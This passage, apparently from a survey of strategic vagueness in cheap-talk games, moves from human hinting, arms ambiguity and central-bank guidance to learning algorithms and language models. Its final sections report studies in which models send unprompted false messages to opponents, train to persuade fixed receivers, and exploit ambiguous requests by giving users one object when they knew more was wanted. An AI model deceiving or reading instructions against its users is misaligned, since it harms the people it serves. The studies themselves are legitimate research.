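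Lee and Pinker also expected a hint's meaning to become less certain as it passed from person to person, which would protect the speaker from gossip. But in the story about a sexual proposition, the students thought that a friend who heard about the hint later would be more certain of its meaning than the woman who had received it. They still rated the hint's meaning as less certain than a plain proposition's at every stage, so hinting offered some protection, but gossip seemed to weaken it.

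*Communication and deniability* notes that a speaker can always deny an implied meaning in theory, but that some denials are much more believable than others.

Scholars also disagree about whether hints are cooperative. In H. P. Grice's influential theory, listeners work out implied meanings by assuming that speakers are cooperating with them. Pinker and colleagues object that the driver is trying to prevent an honest officer from enforcing the law. Johnson (2016), in *Cooperation with Multiple Audiences*, replies that this misrepresents what Grice meant by cooperation. Pinker accepts that hinting requires some cooperation, since otherwise people would not talk at all. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what to call cooperation, and it doesn't change the driver's calculation.

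### Speaking to two audiences at once

The driver faces one officer and doesn't know which kind, but a public speaker often addresses friendly and hostile listeners at the same time. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analysed this problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989).

Suppose a company knows whether its year was good or bad, and talks to its bank and to a trade union. If the union believes the year was good, it will demand higher wages, which will cost the company 6. The table shows what the company gains, in two cases, when its listeners believe the year was good instead of bad.

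| | Bank believes it | Union believes it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, good year | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Case 1, bad year | −5 | −6 | −11 |
| Case 2, good year | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Case 2, bad year | 4 | −6 | −2 |

In case 1, the company would be honest with the bank in private, because a large loan after a bad year would only get it into trouble. But in public, where the union is also listening, it would always want to claim a bad year, so neither the bank nor the union can learn anything from what it says. A vague phrase such as "a year of transition" would tell them just as much.

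In case 2, the company would always tell the bank in private that the year was good and the union that it was bad, so neither would believe it. But in public, it gains from claiming a good year only when the year was good, so both can believe a plain statement. A second audience can make a speaker either vaguer or more credible, depending on the combined effect of the two audiences' responses on the speaker in each state.

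Election candidates also address people who want different things. A precise promise will put off some of them, but voters with the squared losses used earlier should punish a vague one too. A voter whose ideal policy is 0.5 loses nothing if a candidate promises exactly that, and loses 0.04 on average if the candidate is equally likely to choose 0.3 or 0.7.

Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling used survey experiments to test how voters respond to vague candidates in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009). They found that ambiguity did not repel voters and sometimes attracted them. When candidates had no party label, ambiguity appealed to people who did not mind risk or were unsure of their own views. Party labels made ambiguity more attractive still. People assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their own views, but they did not assume the worst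 about a vague candidate from the other party.

A vague candidate can therefore gain among supporters without losing as much among opponents. This differs from the driver's case, where the hostile listener understands the hint but can't act on it. The candidate's supporters fill in the missing details themselves, and some supporters must be wrong, because the candidate can't hold all the positions they imagine.

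### Weapons that a country neither confirms nor denies

Governments can be vague about their capabilities as well as their aims. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and seems to have encouraged uncertainty about whether it had them in both periods. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use this example in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* to introduce a model of a small country that can refuse inspections to keep others unsure whether it is armed.

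The small country first decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to let in inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the leader of a big power decides whether to attack. A dove never wants to attack, a hawk always does, and an opportunist wants to attack only if the small country is unarmed.

Suppose the leader has a 50 percent chance of being a dove, a 30 percent chance of being an opportunist and a 20 percent chance of being a hawk. An attack lowers the small country's payoff by 100 if it is unarmed and by 20 if it is armed. A weapons programme lowers its payoff by 16 and succeeds half the time.

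If everyone can see whether the country is armed, it faces a 50 percent chance of attack without weapons and a 20 percent chance with them. Weapons reduce its expected loss from an attack from 50 to 4, so having them is worth 46. Investing gives the country a 50 percent chance of getting them, which is worth 23. That is more than the cost of 16, so the country invests.

Now suppose that nobody can see whether the country is armed, so acquiring weapons does not change the chance of attack. If that chance is 40 percent, the weapons are worth only 32, because they reduce the damage from an attack but do not deter one. A half chance of getting them is worth 16, which is what the programme costs, so the country is indifferent about investing. In equilibrium it invests just often enough that a third of the opportunists hold back, and because they cannot tell whether it is armed, it is protected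 even when it has no weapons.

In this example, ambiguity lowers the small country's average loss, including the cost of any weapons programme, from 43 to 40. The big power may also benefit because the small country is less likely to arm. Baliga and Sjöström describe ambiguity as a substitute for acquiring weapons.

Unlike the earlier example of sellers and certificates, this arrangement does not unravel in Baliga and Sjöström's model, even though an armed country might seem to gain by proving that it has weapons. The model includes a small chance that the country's leader is dangerous and might share the weapons with terrorists. If a country unexpectedly reveals its weapons, the big power suspects that it has such a leader and becomes more likely to attack. Even an armed country whose leader isn't dangerous therefore prefers to say nothing.

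Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed, and others to leave alone a country they would have attacked if they had known it was defenceless. The first mistake hurts both sides. If it is common enough, the small country would be better off under full disclosure, even when its ambiguity benefits the big power.

Leaders of the big power also differ in whether they want to know if the small country is armed. Hawks and doves have already decided whether to attack, so they prefer ambiguity, which makes the small country less likely to arm. Some opportunists would rather know. In one equilibrium, these opportunists send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, and the small country responds by investing in weapons for certain. Hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, so the small country can't use it to tell the leaders most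 likely to attack from those least likely to.

The big power no longer benefits if weapons are so expensive that a country known to be unarmed would not buy them anyway. Uncertainty about a country's weapons can also fail to deter an attack, as it did in Iraq before the US-led invasion of 2003.

### Ambiguous promises of defence

The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the usual reasoning as dual deterrence, meaning that the uncertainty should restrain both Beijing and Taipei. A plain refusal to help would invite a Chinese attack, while a plain promise might lead Taiwan to take more risks or spend less on its own defence.

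If China and Taiwan both put the chance of American intervention at 50 percent, the policy would partly deter China and give Taiwan some incentive to defend itself. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* presents a model in which ambiguity does better on both counts because neither side knows the odds. If the chance could be anything from 30 to 70 percent and each government plans for its own worst case, Beijing acts as if it were 70 percent and Taipei as if it were 30 percent. In the model, such a policy deters China as much as a promise would, while Taiwan invests in its defense as if no help were coming.

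This result depends heavily on governments responding to unknown odds by planning for the worst. The German students who faced an urn with unknown contents showed only a slight tendency to do this, and it is unclear whether governments would show a stronger one. Governments might also be optimistic. If Beijing assumed the United States would stay out and Taipei assumed the United States would fight, the same ambiguity would have the opposite effect.

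Benson notes in *Constructing International Security* that people have blamed many wars on ambiguous commitments, most famously Britain's in July 1914. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany British neutrality nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* also predicts when a great power will give up ambiguity. The policy works only for a country that is much stronger than its rival. Once China can offer Taiwan a credible guarantee, the United States has to make a firm promise to keep Taiwan from changing sides. The paper therefore argues that the United States is about to abandon ambiguity. However, an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) said that a new US strategy document discussed deterrence less directly and left Taiwan's political status more ambiguous.

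### When markets react too strongly

A sender may also be vague to avoid a harmful response that isn't a punishment. Stein attributed the Federal Reserve's vagueness to a conflict of interest, but a central bank might also be vague because investors would react too strongly to a more exact statement.

Lakdawala, Seo and Shim (2026), in *On the optimal precision of central bank communication*, model a central bank that chooses how precisely to describe the future path of interest rates. The clearer its guidance, the more investors rely on it and the more sharply bond prices move when the outlook shifts. Households own long-term bonds, often through pension funds, so these swings change their wealth and can affect how much they spend.

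In an interview with Wake Forest University, Lakdawala compared this to meeting a friend for lunch. Someone who promises to come "around noon" can arrive at 12:10 without causing trouble, but if they promised to come at 12:02, the friend will be anxious by then. The Federal Reserve has tried both approaches. In 2011 it said rates would stay low "at least through mid-2013", while at other times it has said only that its decisions would depend on the data.

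Lakdawala and colleagues studied how the market for US government debt reacted to Federal Reserve announcements from 1994 through 2025. When the Fed's guidance was more precise, the market responded more strongly to news about the path of interest rates.

That finding supports one step in the argument, but it doesn't establish that investors overreact, because sensible investors should respond more to a clear signal than to a vague one. The claim that households are harmed comes from the model. The Federal Reserve also chooses when to be precise, so if it tends to give exact guidance at unusual moments, the circumstances may explain some of the stronger reaction.

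Precise guidance from a central bank helps investors tell a temporary change in rates from a lasting change in policy, so Lakdawala and colleagues do not conclude that central banks should always say less. Precision is riskier when the uncertainty is about where rates will go over several years.

How much the public trusts a central bank may matter too. Gáti and Handlan's *Reputation for Confidence* represents announcements as ranges, with narrower ranges being more precise. According to Central Banking's *Central banks speak opaquely to avoid overreaction*, the paper finds that central banks tend to speak more clearly when they know their reputations are low. This makes sense if a doubtful public would react too little without clear language, while vaguer language keeps a trusting public from overreacting.

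## What learning algorithms do when trained inside the game

In the laboratory, people had a few dozen rounds to learn how others used messages. A computer program can play the same game ten million times, and it can start with no language, no aversion to lying and no concept of a listener. If its messages still become coarse when interests conflict, payoffs alone are enough to produce strategic vagueness.

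### Learning from a table of payoffs

The programs in the main studies use a simple method called *tabular Q-learning*. The sender's program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each cell holds a number, Q, which is the program's current estimate of the payoff from sending that message in that state. In each round the program sees the state, sends a message and gets a payoff r, which depends on the receiver's action. It then corrects the one cell it has just used:

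new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far a single payoff moves the estimate. Q-learning normally adds a term for future payoffs, but that term drops out here because a message does not affect which state comes next.

Suppose α is 0.1, the bias is 0.12 and the state is 0.4, so the sender's ideal action is 0.52. The program sends its third message, which has an estimated payoff of −0.10, and the receiver chooses 0.3. The actual payoff is −(0.52 − 0.3)², or about −0.048, which is above the estimate. The estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to about −0.095, and the program becomes slightly more likely to send the third message the next time the state is 0.4. Its estimates for the other messages stay the same because this round gave no information about their payoffs.

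The program therefore has to try messages that currently look worse. A common rule, *softmax*, gives each message a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two messages have estimates of −0.02 and −0.05, the better one is 1.35 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.1, and 20 times as likely at 0.01. Researchers usually start with a high temperature, so that the program explores widely, and then lower it.

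Standard theorems guarantee that the sender's program eventually learns the best messages if the receiver never changes. They don't apply when the receiver is also learning, because each program keeps changing the payoffs the other is estimating. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that researchers often treat other learners as part of a fixed environment, which is correct only if those learners have stopped changing.

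### Two programs that learn together

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two such programs play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The state was one of six evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The sender chose among six messages, and the receiver chose among 11 actions. The receiver had its own table, with a row for each message and a column for each action. Both programs' temperatures fell towards zero. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and each simulation lasted up to ten million rounds.

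The messages meant nothing at the start, but the programs nearly always ended up in a partition equilibrium. The sender's messages carried less information as the bias grew. For comparison, the next table gives the most informative partition at each bias, derived from the same indifference condition as in the continuous game.

| Bias | Most informative partition of the six states | Receiver's average loss |
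|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | Every state separate | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0 alone; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 0.037 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0 alone; all the others together | 0.067 |
| Above 0.30 | All together (babbling) | 0.117 |

At biases between 0.10 and 0.30, the programs settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They tended to switch to the less informative one when the sender was close to indifferent between the two. At a bias of 0.14, for example, the ideal action for a sender in state 0 is 0.14. In the three-group partition, the honest message leads to an action of 0 and the next message up leads to 0.3, so the sender's payoff from honesty is only 0.006 higher. The sender can easily miss a difference that small while the receiver is still trying out actions at random.

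The programs fell further short of the best equilibrium when the bias was small. Full revelation is an equilibrium at any bias up to 0.10, but the programs reached it only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they were already using the three-group partition. Longer exploration brought the results closer to the best equilibrium.

The main results held up when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states, messages or actions, or the shape of the losses. In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, and the sender earned more. The researchers had no convincing explanation, though they suspected that this happened because the receiver had several equally good actions.

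Unlike the people in Cai and Wang's experiments, these programs did not overcommunicate. That fits the level-k explanation, which assumes that people's reasoning starts from the literal truth, because the programs' messages had no literal meaning at the start.

### A receiver who always knows the code

In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the sender learns by trial and error. The receiver always knows how likely the sender currently is to send each message in each state, and takes the best action given that knowledge, but can't tell whether a particular message was a random experiment. The motivating example is a rental platform like Airbnb that suggests prices to many hosts, none of whom can influence the algorithm alone.

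When the sender and receiver want the same thing, babbling does not last. Suppose there are 21 states from 0 to 1 and the sender uses 21 messages equally often in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. If the sender starts by chance to send one message twice as often in state 0.9, the receiver's best response to that message rises to 0.518. That response is better for the sender in high states and worse in low ones, so the sender learns to use the message more in high states and less in low ones. The receiver's response then rises further, and the message comes to indicate a high state.

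Calvano and colleagues proved that, once random experiments are rare enough, learning can settle only on patterns where the sender groups only neighbouring states, neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state, and the middle state stands alone. With 21 states, the least informative such pattern reveals 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 exactly and has groups of two, three and four states on either side. Even this pattern achieves 98 percent of the possible gain, where babbling counts as 0 and full revelation as 100. This minimum percentage gets closer to 100 as the number of states grows.

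The simulations stayed within the limit. The sender ended up with between 98.0 and 99.5 percent of the possible gain in 1,000 runs that started from babbling, and between 98.5 and 99.7 percent in runs that started from full revelation. None finished at full revelation, although both sides would have been better off there.

### How exploration blurs messages

The missing one or two percent comes from exploration. Suppose the sender reports the exact state 90 percent of the time and picks a message at random the other 10 percent. A receiver who hears "0.90" knows the message might be random, in which case the state is 0.5 on average. The best response is therefore 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86.

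The sender wants an action of 0.90 in this state, and the message "0.95" now gets 0.905. The program therefore learns to exaggerate, even though it has no conflict of interest with the receiver. It also overstates other high states and understates low ones. Near each end of the scale, it has no more extreme messages left to use, so several states share the same message.

If only one message in a thousand were random, the receiver's caution would be too slight for the sender to gain by exaggerating. But the program explores much more than that early in training, and it can get stuck with the groups it forms then. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the program nearly always escaped these groups and reached full revelation.

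### Why the partitions don't last

A conflict of interest changes the result. Calvano and colleagues proved that if the bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), their learning sender has no chance of settling on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. Since they also proved that learning can settle only close to an equilibrium, the sender's strategy has to keep changing.

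A partition has fewer groups than there are messages, so some messages may be left over. In the fund example, where "low" leads to an investment of 0.13 and "high" to one of 0.63, suppose the adviser also has a third word and uses it only when experimenting at random. The word carries no information about the state, so the client invests 0.50 after hearing it. An adviser who knows that the state is 0.38 wants the client to invest exactly 0.50 and will learn to use the third word instead of "high", which breaks up the partition.

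In ordinary equilibrium theory, the client can read an unexpected word as another way of saying "high", so the adviser gains nothing by using it. If the adviser constantly experiments at random, the client can't read it that way, because every unused word then means the same thing, that the adviser is experimenting.

The sender could also use the extra messages as synonyms, such as "high" and "very high" for the same group of states. But if it happened to say "very high" slightly more often in the highest states, the receiver would respond to that message with a slightly higher action. The two messages would then gradually take on different meanings, through the same process that makes babbling unstable.

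### Reports that keep inflating

The proof doesn't show what happens instead, so Calvano and colleagues ran simulations with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2. In a typical run, the sender used one message for all states above some threshold, though some runs had more than one such group at the top. Below the threshold, the sender came close to revealing the exact state, but it kept changing which message stood for which state.

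The researchers call this pattern an "escalator". With a bias of 0.1, a sender in state 0.10 wants an action of 0.20. Reporting the state exactly gets an action of only 0.10, so the sender learns to send the message for a higher state. That message now covers lower states too, so the receiver responds to it with a lower action. The sender then does better in the higher state by moving up to another message, and the exaggeration spreads to higher states.

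In the fund example, a similar spiral ended with nearly every figure at the top of the scale, but here the sender can reuse the messages it abandons at the bottom. Once it sends the lowest message, which used to stand for 0, only by accident, the receiver responds to it with 0.5. The sender's ideal response in state 0.40 is 0.5, so it starts using that message for 0.40, and the cycle continues.

Averaged over 1,000 runs, the sender and receiver both earned more than in the best equilibrium, probably because the sender changes its strategy gradually while the receiver adjusts at once. The sender could always gain by exaggerating more, but by the time it has learned to do so, the receiver has already corrected for it. Slow learning thus works a little like the commitment to honesty that the fund adviser would have liked to make.

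Lowering the temperature more slowly, which is different from learning more slowly, helped when interests were aligned but eventually reduced the sender's payoff when they conflicted. So a designer who doesn't know whether users share the algorithm's goal can't simply have it explore for as long as possible.

### What separates the two studies

The two studies model different receivers and different kinds of exploration, so their results may be compatible even though one finds partition equilibria and the other proves that learning can't settle on them.

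| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Learns by trial and error alongside the sender | Always responds optimally to the sender's current strategy |
| Exploration | Fades to nothing | Falls to a small permanent level |
| Evidence under conflict | Simulations | Proof that no equilibrium is stable; simulations of what happens instead |
| Sender's strategy under conflict | Settles, nearly always on a partition | Keeps changing |
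| Information under conflict | At or below the best equilibrium | Enough to give both sides more than the best equilibrium |

Both differences probably matter. Once two programs stop exploring, the receiver's response to an unused message stops changing, so the sender never gains a reason to use it again. With permanent exploration and a fully informed receiver, every unused message eventually becomes attractive to the sender in some state.

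Condorelli and Furlan are therefore the better guide when the audience learns by trial and error at about the same pace as the sender. Such a sender can become coarse in roughly the way Crawford and Sobel predicted, without reasoning about the audience. If the audience keeps up with every change, as in Calvano and colleagues, an optimised sender would be coarse mainly about the highest states. Its other messages would be fairly precise, but their meanings would change over time. Someone who compared months of these messages with the facts could conclude that they were nearly worthless, even though receivers understood each one when it was sent.

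Few real audiences could keep up this well. Calvano and colleagues showed that their results carry over to a receiver who also learns, but only if the receiver's learning becomes much faster than the sender's. They suspect that a receiver who lagged would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. They conclude that platforms using such algorithms are "naturally protected" against very uninformative communication. But that protection may not reach the people who most need it, because someone like an Airbnb host who sees one suggested price a day has little chance of working out a code that keeps shifting.

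### From lookup tables to large models

Earlier research with neural networks had mostly discouraging results when the agents' interests conflicted. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao and colleagues (2018) found that self-interested agents failed to use a cheap-talk channel while bargaining. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) showed that agents could learn to communicate when their interests partly overlapped.

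Their sender and receiver were networks that played on a circle, with the sender's ideal point a fixed angle away from the receiver's. The sender conveyed less information as the angle grew, and almost none once it reached about 120 degrees out of a possible 180. As with the learning sender in Calvano and colleagues, play generally didn't settle. A circle has no top end where exaggerated reports can pile up, and nobody has worked out the equilibria of this game, so the results can't show whether the networks did better or worse than theory predicts. They do show that the link between conflict and lost information also occurs in learners that don't use lookup tables.

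Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguished communication from manipulation, in which the sender's influence leaves the receiver worse off. In a negotiation game, one of their agents learned to hide its proposal when staying silent brought it a higher reward.

Large language models differ from these programs in ways that could change the outcome. A table for 21 states and 21 messages has only 441 cells, so a program can try each one thousands of times. A language model can't try every sentence in every situation, and has to apply what it learns about one sentence to similar ones. It also starts with words that readers already understand. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond lookup tables, but they tested the effect of existing meanings. In some simulations they added a small penalty for departing from a message's literal meaning, or made a share of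 receivers credulous. The same patterns appeared, and the sender came to use the messages with their literal meanings.

The receiver may matter more than the size of the model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, to argue for a given claim. The receiver was another language model, which rated the claim on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The sender's reward rose with this rating, and the receiver did not change during training.

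Three rounds of argument moved the receiver by 0.21 points on average before training and by 0.38 after. The average shift also rose for two models the sender had not trained with, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points for one and from 0.80 to 0.87 for the other.

This sender always wanted more support, whatever the facts, so a calibrated receiver would have learned to ignore its messages if they had been pure cheap talk. But arguments can contain reasons and evidence that a listener can check, so some of the shift may have been justified. None of the receivers could learn from experience with the sender. Its success with new receivers therefore shows that its methods worked on several language models, but leaves open whether they would keep working on a receiver who learned from being misled.

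The mix of receivers in training also affects what a sender learns. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares senders trained only against receivers who update their beliefs by the rules of probability with senders trained against receivers who depart from those rules in various ways. Training against the varied receivers produced more robust persuasion. Three small models trained this way changed receivers' beliefs more than GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model without that training.

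A fixed receiver also removes the main reason for sending coarse messages, because it never starts to discount exact figures. If a language model becomes vague when trained against a fixed scoring model, the cause must therefore be what the scoring model rewards.

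## What language models say when their interests differ from the listener's

The programs in those simulations learned to communicate by playing the game, whereas a commercial language model has already been trained in a language the receiver understands. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models send coarse messages when a prompt gives them a conflict of interest. The models mostly named an exact figure instead, the state plus their own bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the state.

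### Crawford and Sobel's game in a prompt

The researchers used the version of the game with uniform states and squared losses. In the prompt, they gave each model the state to six decimal places, its bias and its payoff formula, and asked for one short message. They used three wordings of the prompt. One only described the game, one included an instruction to maximize the model's own payoff, and one included a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the researchers tested each model on the same 200 states for every combination of bias and wording.

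The original plan covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They collected 39,569 messages, including those from the follow-up tests. They left Llama out of the averages because it broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its messages.

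A statistical program, the *decoder*, took the place of a calibrated receiver. For each message, it learned from the same model's other messages what such a message usually meant, then estimated the state.

The researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated how many bits of information the decoder's estimate gave about which bin contained the state. They divided the result by log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, the amount needed to identify the bin, so full revelation scores 1 and babbling scores 0. In the equilibrium for a bias of 0.12, where the sender says only "low" or "high", a message supplies about 0.79 bits on average, which gives a score of 0.183.

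| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every state separate | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

### The state plus the bias

When the state was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, the models typically sent the message "0.52", the sum of the two. With no bias, they reported the state itself. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias.

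The scores in the table fall as the bias grows, as theory predicts, but the models' rule was to add the same amount to every state, not to group states into intervals. That rule loses no information, so the decline must come from messages that broke it or from errors in decoding the messages.

People overcommunicate in this game too, and the level-1 senders in Cai and Wang's experiment also added their bias to the truth. A receiver who took the number at face value here would choose 0.52 when the state is 0.40, which is what the sender wants. That receiver would lose about 0.014 on average, still less than the 0.035 a receiver loses in the two-interval equilibrium.

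Whether the models were honest is less clear. If "0.52" is a report of the state, it is false. But the prompt asked only for a message, so "0.52" could also be a recommendation. The information score can't settle this, because a false statement gets full marks if a decoder can recover the state from it. Stressing honesty instead of payoffs made almost no difference to the score. The 99.5 percent figure covers all three prompt wordings, so at that level of bias the models added the bias to the state even when the prompt stressed honesty.

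### Telling the models how many intervals to use

In a follow-up test, the researchers also stated in the prompt that the equilibrium divides the scale into intervals, and gave their number but not their boundaries. They then checked how often a model named one of the correct intervals, such as "between 0.26 and 1" for a bias of 0.12.

As a control, they repeated the test with the number of intervals set too high by two. No equilibrium has that many intervals. At a bias of 0.12, for example, four intervals, each 0.48 longer than the one before, would fit on the scale only if the shortest had a length of −0.47. A model that works out the partition itself might notice the problem, while one that only follows the instruction would produce four intervals anyway. The ranges below cover the four positive biases.

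| Model | Named a correct interval when given the right number | Named a correct interval when given the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without reasoning | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models could be very accurate. At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed two boundaries at 0.180 and 0.512, close to the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51. But when given the wrong number, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly overrode it and gave the true partition. GPT-5.5 tended to answer with labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the right number might come from working out the equilibrium or from producing a partition for whatever number it receives. The formula for the boundaries is also standard and probably appears in the models' training data, so the test can't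 show whether a model derived the answer or remembered it.

None of the models used the equilibrium partition without the hint, and misunderstanding can't fully explain that. When asked outside the game for the sender's and the receiver's ideal actions, the reasoning models gave both correctly in 41 of 45 cases, and the other models did so in 39 of 60.

### How the decoder hid the result

In the first analysis, even the reasoning models had appeared unable to produce the equilibrium. The decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked when the messages were bare numbers like "0.52", but after the hint, some messages took the form "Interval 7" and others "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". The decoder read these as 7 and 0.51 and put both on the same scale.

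At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named a correct interval in 80 percent of its messages, but the original analysis reported only two intervals and an information score of 0.170. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then changed the decoder to treat single numbers, ranges and labels separately. The revised analysis found six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529.

The formula for counting intervals was also wrong. It added a penalty of 5.3 for each interval, but even a perfect fit could reduce the total error by only about 17, so the formula could never return a count above two, even for a sender who followed a seven-interval partition exactly.

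The original analysis gave no sign of the mistake, which the researchers found by reading the messages. They then added a check that searches the text for a stated interval and compares it with the theory. The percentages in the table come from that check, so they don't depend on the decoder. A similar error could easily affect other studies of vagueness, because a sender who becomes less precise will often change the format of the message too.

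### Where vagueness would have paid

The decoder learned each model's habits and corrected for them, so a model that always added 0.12 lost about as little as an honest one, and much less than it would have lost in the equilibrium. With the hint, the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. These results therefore don't show that language models have no tendency towards strategic vagueness.

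The decoder in effect gave the models the commitment that the fund adviser lacked. It fitted its corrections to all of a model's messages at once, so the model could gain nothing by habitually exaggerating more. The prompt didn't mention this and said only that a receiver would read the message and act. The models' choice benefited them, but that may not be why they made it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the study doesn't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender, and they name that as the next experiment to run.

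An experiment could use credulous receivers and penalize false statements. When the state is 0.40, a true range such as "between 0.40 and 0.64" could then serve the sender better than a false "0.52". If a model gave such ranges to credulous receivers but exact figures to calibrated ones, that would show that its vagueness depends on how the receiver responds.

Another version would put the sender at risk of punishment for a plain statement, like the driver who might be talking to an honest officer. The researchers could vary the share of receivers who punish plain statements and see whether messages become less direct as that share rises. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some models choose indirect messages when plain ones would be punished.

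### Misstating a choice already made

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, gave 18 models a chance to mislead an opponent outright, whereas in the benchmark even an exaggerated number helped the receiver. In their main game, one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model privately chose A or B, then sent a message in its own words before the opponent chose. The prompt contained no instruction to deceive.

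The researchers compared this game with four other versions in which a false message would be less useful or the prompt discouraged sending one. Each model played each version 144 times. A message counted as false if it stated the opposite of the model's actual choice.

| Change to the game | Models that sent significantly fewer false messages, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | 11 |
| The players do best by cooperating | 4 |
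| The opponent has already chosen | 11 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 |

Many models were thus more likely to misstate their choice when doing so could affect the opponent. The effect of payoffs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only four models, so the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The moral reminder eliminated false messages from GPT-4 Turbo, but they remained fairly common from Llama 3 70B.

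The highest rate of false messages in the competitive game was about 50 percent, which is what babbling would produce. When half of a model's messages are false, the opponent learns nothing from them, whereas if the model always lied, the opponent could reverse each message to get the truth. Taylor and Bergen point out that a rational sender would choose 50 percent against a rational opponent, but they don't think their data show that the models reasoned this way.

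In the cooperative game, both players did best if they both chose A, but B was safer. The models said A and chose B in 244 rounds, and did the reverse in only 66. This looks like an attempt to get the other player's cooperation without relying on it. Messages can also lead models to repeat their choices. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that small models in repeated games switched actions between rounds 64 percent of the time on average without messages and 19 percent with them.

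The results depend on what a model assumes its opponent knows. The original prompt didn't specify this, and Taylor and Bergen counted a false message as deceptive on the assumption that the opponent would believe it. When they specified the opponent's knowledge for one model, Llama 3 70B, it sent significantly fewer false messages in the competitive game. The study also provides little evidence about vagueness, because a message that named neither choice did not count as false. The results therefore would not distinguish a model that evaded the subject from one that told the truth.

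### Reading an instruction in one's own favour

A vague message also gives the listener some freedom. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. Giving away one technically complies, although a person who asks for some pencils almost certainly wants more than one.

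Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. When asked separately, both models always predicted that the user wanted more than one, so they had not misunderstood the request. Neither model gave away more when it had 10,000 objects instead of ten, or when the objects were cheap. Other models, including most of the Qwen series, usually gave away more than one object, and gave away more when they had more.

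A second experiment used rules with two possible readings. Suppose a client pays 30 percent tax if they live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity, and 10 percent otherwise. The client has donated but is unmarried and lives in New York. The rule can be read in two ways:

- (lives in Texas and is married) or has donated: the client pays 30 percent.
- lives in Texas and (is married or has donated): the client pays 10 percent.

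The researchers also swapped the two tax rates. If a model always used the same reading, its client would then pay 20 percent on average, and if it picked whichever reading suited the client, the client would pay less. The larger models' clients did pay less, but many of these models also predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay the lower rate, so they may not have treated the two sides' interests as conflicting. A card game with rules of the same form avoided this problem, because the models correctly predicted that an opponent would want them to score fewer points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most in both settings, though it was far from choosing the favourable reading every time.

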